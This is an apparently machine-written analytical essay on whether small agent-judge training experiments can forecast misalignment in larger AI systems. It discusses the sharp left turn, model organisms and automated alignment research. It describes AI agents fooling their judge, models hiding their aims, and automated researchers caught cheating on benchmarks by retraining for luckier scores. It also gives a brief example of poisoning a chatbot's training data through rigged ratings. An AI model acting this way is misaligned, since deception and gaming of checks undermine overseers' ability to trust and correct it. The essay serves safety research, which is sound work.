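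In the comments on *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one researcher doubted that training experiments could reveal much about what a model wants, as opposed to what its training forces it to do. Another replied that the amount of training needed is informative. If one policy takes far more pressure to instil than another, the model was probably inclined toward the easier one. An agent–judge experiment can measure how hard a value is to shift by varying the size of the bonus. Suppose a bonus of a quarter of a mark shifts gambling by 10 points, but the same shift in honesty takes two full marks. Honesty is then harder to shift under that judge, regardless of what the agent "wants".

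An experimenter can also test whether gambling is a useful stand-in for other values by measuring several values in, say, 40 runs. It is useful if the runs with the largest shifts in gambling also have the largest shifts in honesty. Hubinger describes a related pattern in larger systems, where models that learned to cheat on training tasks later misbehaved much more broadly. If the shifts are unrelated, a result about gambling doesn't show how other values shift.

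### Whether a trend could break without warning

Soares's main argument is that training tends to push AI systems toward good reasoning, because many different tasks teach the same general lessons about reasoning and planning, but no comparable force pushes their goals toward the ones that developers intended. Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but once people could reason about reproduction, they invented contraception. Soares expects that as AI systems become more capable, their abilities will at some point extend far beyond their training environments while their good behaviour fails to follow, and calls this the "sharp left turn".

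The post imagines a company that trains systems to follow instructions in games, accept being shut down, avoid side effects and answer moral questions. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system becomes much more capable, and the training that made it accept shutdown stops working. Self-improvement is one way this could happen, but Soares doesn't think it is the only one.

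Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, adds that the problems are difficult because researchers have to succeed on "the first critical try". He thinks ordinary science could solve them given a century and as many retries as it needed.

Neither author discusses agent–judge loops in these arguments, but if the arguments are applied to such loops, they imply that every model in an affordable sweep lies before the turn. Extrapolation from small agents would then be less reliable than any confidence interval suggests.

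The main reply is that capability grows through many generations of deployed models, so failures should become visible while they are still small. This assumes that failures stay visible. Suppose models become able to hide their aims reliably at one level of capability, and able to do catastrophic harm only at a much higher one. Researchers could then study only models below the first level, and would have to assume, without testing, that their findings hold up to the second.

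*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomously AI systems work and how much people supervise them. An experimenter could vary supervision by having a person check the kept answers every round, every fifth round or never in otherwise identical loops. A sudden rise in drift as supervision falls would be a small example of the kind of break Soares expects, while a gradual rise would count mildly against his view.

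The coding study shows how misleading a short series of models can be. On the polygon problem, openness and conservation scored about the same with Claude Haiku, the weakest model tested, but openness led by about 86,000 points with Claude Sonnet and by 60,000 with Opus. A researcher who tested only Haiku would have concluded that value statements make no difference, and one who added Sonnet might have expected an even larger gap with Opus. The warning sign was that Haiku's programs hardly improved from session to session, so there was little progress for any values to influence. Experimenters can foresee this kind of break in a trend by checking that each model can do the task.

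### Planted causes and missing controls

Hubinger and colleagues listed the artificiality of planted causes as one of the risks of their own programme. A remedy that works on a goal given in a prompt may fail on a goal formed in pretraining. Their solution was to plant the same behaviour in several ways, which helps, but the methods could share a weakness. If every planted habit is recent and shallow, the experiments could give consistent results that don't hold for natural habits. A better solution is to directly compare a planted judge bias with a natural one of equal strength, which nobody has yet done in a full loop.

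Weak controls make this premise harder to assess, as the coding study illustrates. On the 2048 task, agents with the irrelevant text scored significantly below agents with no values. Comparing only a value statement with an empty file might have led researchers to attribute to the values an effect that any extra text could produce. But the 2048 result could be due to chance. If the text had no real effect, at least one of six tasks would still show a significant difference about 26% of the time, and the six tasks together showed none. An agent–judge experiment needs an equivalent control, such as a judge with an added instruction unrelated to the value or to quality.

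### Whether a result would change a decision

Even a sound experiment may not be worth doing if nobody would act differently because of it. Suppose a developer could add a human audit to a self-training pipeline. The audit costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the pipeline drifts, so it is worthwhile if the chance of drift exceeds 10%. Before deciding, the developer can run a small loop that shows drift 70% of the time if the pipeline would drift and 30% if it wouldn't.

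| Belief that the pipeline will drift | After drift in the small loop | After no drift | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1% | No audit either way |
| 8% | 17% | 4% | Audit only after drift |
| 30% | 50% | 16% | Audit either way |

The experiment affects the decision only if the developer's initial belief lies between about 5% and 21%. People who are confident in either direction will see little use in it, perhaps reasonably. But the range depends on the experiment's quality. If the small loop gave the right answer 90% of the time in both cases, it would affect the decision for initial beliefs between about 1% and 50%. Independent ground truth, more seeds and longer runs are worth adding largely because they widen this range.

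Researchers who could run agent–judge experiments could also work on other problems. Hubinger's list of priorities includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Behaviour may become harder to check as models improve, but Hubinger sees no equally basic reason why a model's internal workings should become harder to check. A researcher who agrees might spend the next year on interpretability instead of agent–judge experiments.

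The two kinds of work are partly complementary. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger describes model organisms as test cases for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. If a developer argues that its monitor would detect drift, a loop with known drift can test that claim. Hubinger also suspects that once people can no longer evaluate models reliably, the best evidence for a training method will come from trying it on model organisms beforehand. Small loops are still useful for testing monitors even if they are poor at forecasting, because there is little reason to trust a monitor with a larger agent if it misses drift in a 4-billion-parameter one.

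### One null result, several readings

Researchers disagree most when an experiment finds no failures. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* treats difficulty in producing failures as evidence that alignment is easier than people expected. On Soares's view, a lack of failures in weak systems is to be expected whether alignment is easy or hard. Others would question whether an experiment with ten rounds and three seeds could have detected a failure at all.

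These readings correspond to different estimates of how likely the null result would be if large loops do drift. In the illustration below, all three readers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that large loops drift. They also agree that the experiment would find nothing 90% of the time if large loops were stable.

| Reader's view | Chance of finding nothing if large loops drift | Belief after no drift | Belief after drift |
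|---|---|---|---|
| Small and large loops share a mechanism | 30% | 8% | 64% |
| The test was probably too small | 70% | 16% | 43% |
| Drift needs far more capable systems | 90% | 20% | 20% |

If a null result is equally likely in both of the table's cases, then so is drift in the small loop, and neither result is evidence for one case over the other. It is therefore inconsistent, though common, to dismiss every reassuring result because the experiment was too small and then cite an alarming result from the same kind of experiment.

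A positive control can settle part of the argument. If the same loop reliably detects a planted bias of known strength, the test wasn't too small for an effect of that size, and the second reader should move toward the first reader's view, though the third has no reason to. Asking people to write down these percentages before the run would show which disagreement they have and stop them from choosing an interpretation to suit the result.

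### Costs and risks

The money involved is small by the standards of AI research, and the larger cost is researchers' time. The risks are harder to estimate.

One objection to the work is that its methods help people build self-improving systems. Pope argued in 2023 that most of the harm would happen anyway, because companies already have commercial reasons to let models select and write training data. Pope also expected the work to bring steady gains rather than a sudden leap in ability, and promised to limit publication if that changed. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is less comfortable with such reasoning, arguing that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities, and that the power of these systems is dangerous even if none goes rogue.

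Nielsen's argument is about alignment research in general, but it would apply here too. Restoring the variety of candidate answers keeps a value changing, and it would also get a stalled training loop improving again. A method that predicts when an agent will start to fool its judge lets a developer run the loop unattended for longer. Measurements of unwanted change seem safer to share than methods for keeping a loop productive. Pope makes a similar point about tools for discovering unexpected behaviour, which developers are less likely to build themselves because they already measure the abilities that earn money.

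Publishing how much bias it takes to shift an agent's values could also help attackers. In one of Pope's examples, someone prompts a chatbot to express an opinion and then rates the answer highly, hoping the developer will train on it. If a paper reported how small a bias is enough, such a person would know how much effort to put in.

Another objection is that the experiments deliberately create models with bad properties. Hubinger and colleagues replied in 2023 that the models of the time were too weak to cause serious harm, and that this was a reason to start early with the smallest models that can show the failure. Their argument is still strong for an agent with a few billion parameters and a preference for coin tosses, but weaker for a leading model with internet access and a planted preference for acquiring resources.

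A developer under commercial pressure could misuse a finding of no drift, for example by citing twelve rounds without detected drift in a small agent as a reason to remove human review from a large pipeline. The experimenter can make this less likely by stating in the abstract which model sizes, values and numbers of rounds the result covers.

### Automated researchers and cheap experiments

AI systems can now do much of the experimental work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that looked for ways to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour, and shared their scores on three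 to five benchmarks.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, agents worked on ten failures and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen, and a leading method for each still helped when applied to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on every failure for which those researchers had proposed something. That comparison favours the agents, because only they could test and revise their methods.

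This supports the premise that results carry over to larger models, but only across a small increase in size, a factor of 4.7, and the largest of the original models had 7 billion parameters. Follow-up results from an earlier Anthropic project were less encouraging. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude outperformed people at using a weak model to train a stronger one, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect disappeared on Anthropic's production models.

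The August study also came closer to a realistic case of one model shaping another. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was an independent test in the ten separate experiments, but here Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

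This setup resembles an agent–judge loop, with training methods as the candidates and a set of benchmarks as the judge, and it has some of the same problems. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Even without cheating, the top score partly reflects luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was.

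The check for lost ability was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All ten still passed because the check could reliably detect only falls larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

Automation makes agent–judge experiments much easier to run. The agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding graphics processors, compared with $150 for the human researchers. Full grids, extra seeds and repeated planting therefore become more practical, which addresses many complaints about weak controls. Automation doesn't make measurement easier to the same degree. People inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark, and the agents could work only where a benchmark existed.

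In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) expects evaluation to get harder as models become more capable. People can still read and understand what current models produce. With more capable models, Leike writes, the work would feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. A thousand automated loops scored by one flawed evaluator would then give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Automation strengthens the case for small loops where a trustworthy measure exists, but elsewhere building that measure becomes the bottleneck.

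If agents can fix a measured failure within days, experiments that help researchers notice the failure are more useful than experiments that forecast it. Whether the fixes last is unknown, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't test them after extensive further training. An agent–judge loop could test this with little compute, by taking a model that agents have made less sycophantic and running it for 20 rounds against an ordinary judge.

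Hubinger supports automating alignment research but thinks people must keep working on the hard problems themselves, partly because someone has to align the automated researchers first. *Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a similar position. It lists many ways the plan could fail but urges people to try extremely hard anyway, and it says restraint in building more capable systems is still important because the work needs time.

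### What would change minds

Soares names two things that could count against the sharp left turn: a better theoretical understanding of intelligence, and observing systems pass certain levels of capability without a turn, though Soares can't specify those levels in advance. For agent–judge loops, a reasonable candidate for such a level is the point at which an agent can tell that it is in training and predict how its answers will affect it. If forecasts from smaller agents still held beyond that point, and the agent behaved the same whether or not prompts looked like training, sceptics would have a reason to take small loops more seriously.

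Critics who share the concerns of Summerfield and colleagues should find a result more convincing if drift grows with the dose, reverses when the bias is reversed and doesn't appear with an irrelevant instruction, and if the experimenter predicted all of this beforehand.

Supporters should also be willing to accept evidence against their position. Suppose they record ten forecasts for larger loops, each with an interval that should contain the result 80% of the time. If the method works and the forecasts are independent, there is less than one chance in a thousand that three or fewer intervals will contain the result. That many misses would mean that results from small loops can't be used to forecast large ones, especially if the misses began at one level of capability and there was no sign of them in the smaller runs.
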